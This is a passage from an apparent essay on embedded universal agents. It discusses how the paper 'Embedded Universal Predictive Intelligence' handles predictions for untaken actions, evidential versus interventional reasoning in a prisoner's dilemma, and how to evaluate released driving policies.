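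*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that such agents come to predict each other accurately, and that each plays the best response to its own beliefs. The proof requires the agents' hypotheses to include the true universe, with the agents themselves in it, which is hard to arrange. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies an agent called joint AIXI, which applies a universal prior directly to the sequence of actions and observations. Its own behaviour falls outside its hypotheses, and it fails to learn some adversarial sequences. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* meets the requirement by using idealised machines that all consult the same oracle, which no computer could run. Any practical version would probably violate the requirement.

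### What the joint process leaves open

An agent that treats the joint process as basic still has to predict what would follow actions it never takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* requires the mixture to give every action a positive probability, which can easily be done by including a universe where everything happens at random. But as the agent becomes certain of its own policy, the probabilities of the actions it never takes may shrink to zero. In that case, the paper defines the missing predictions as the limit of a sequence of models in which every action remains possible.

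The predicted result of defecting depends on which sequence of models we choose. Suppose two agents always cooperate in a single round of the dilemma. In one sequence of models, both defect together with probability ε and otherwise both cooperate. In another, each defects independently with probability ε. As ε goes to zero, both sequences approach the same joint process. But if one agent defects, the first sequence predicts that the other will too, which gives the defector a payoff of 1. The second predicts that the other will almost certainly cooperate, which gives the defector close to 3. Since cooperating yields 2, cooperation is better under the first sequence and defection is better under the second. We can't determine from the joint process which sequence to use, just as we couldn't determine from the careful driver's traces what happens to an unbraked car. The paper's objective notion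 of equilibrium therefore assumes that the link between the agents is already fixed, for instance by shared genes or by a designer who makes a program play against itself.

There are reasonable cases both for treating an agent's action as evidence and for treating it as an intervention. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that an agent's deliberation is part of the universe, so no outside force sets its action, and that treating the action as an intervention discards real evidence about similar agents. It adds that today's foundation models also learn conditional probabilities over actions and observations together. This is a good argument when an agent is reasoning about copies of itself, but the agent's conclusions then depend on how its prior links its choices to theirs. The prior can also trap the agent in its usual policy, because merely departing from that policy may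 count as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards.

A company deciding which driving policy to release is in a different position because it sets the policy from outside. It needs to know what will happen under each policy once other drivers have learned to expect it, and the enlarged channel μ(o ‖ h, a, π) describes this. A trial that switches driving styles at random each day can't show this. Releasing a different policy in each of several similar towns, and waiting for people there to get used to it, would come closer.
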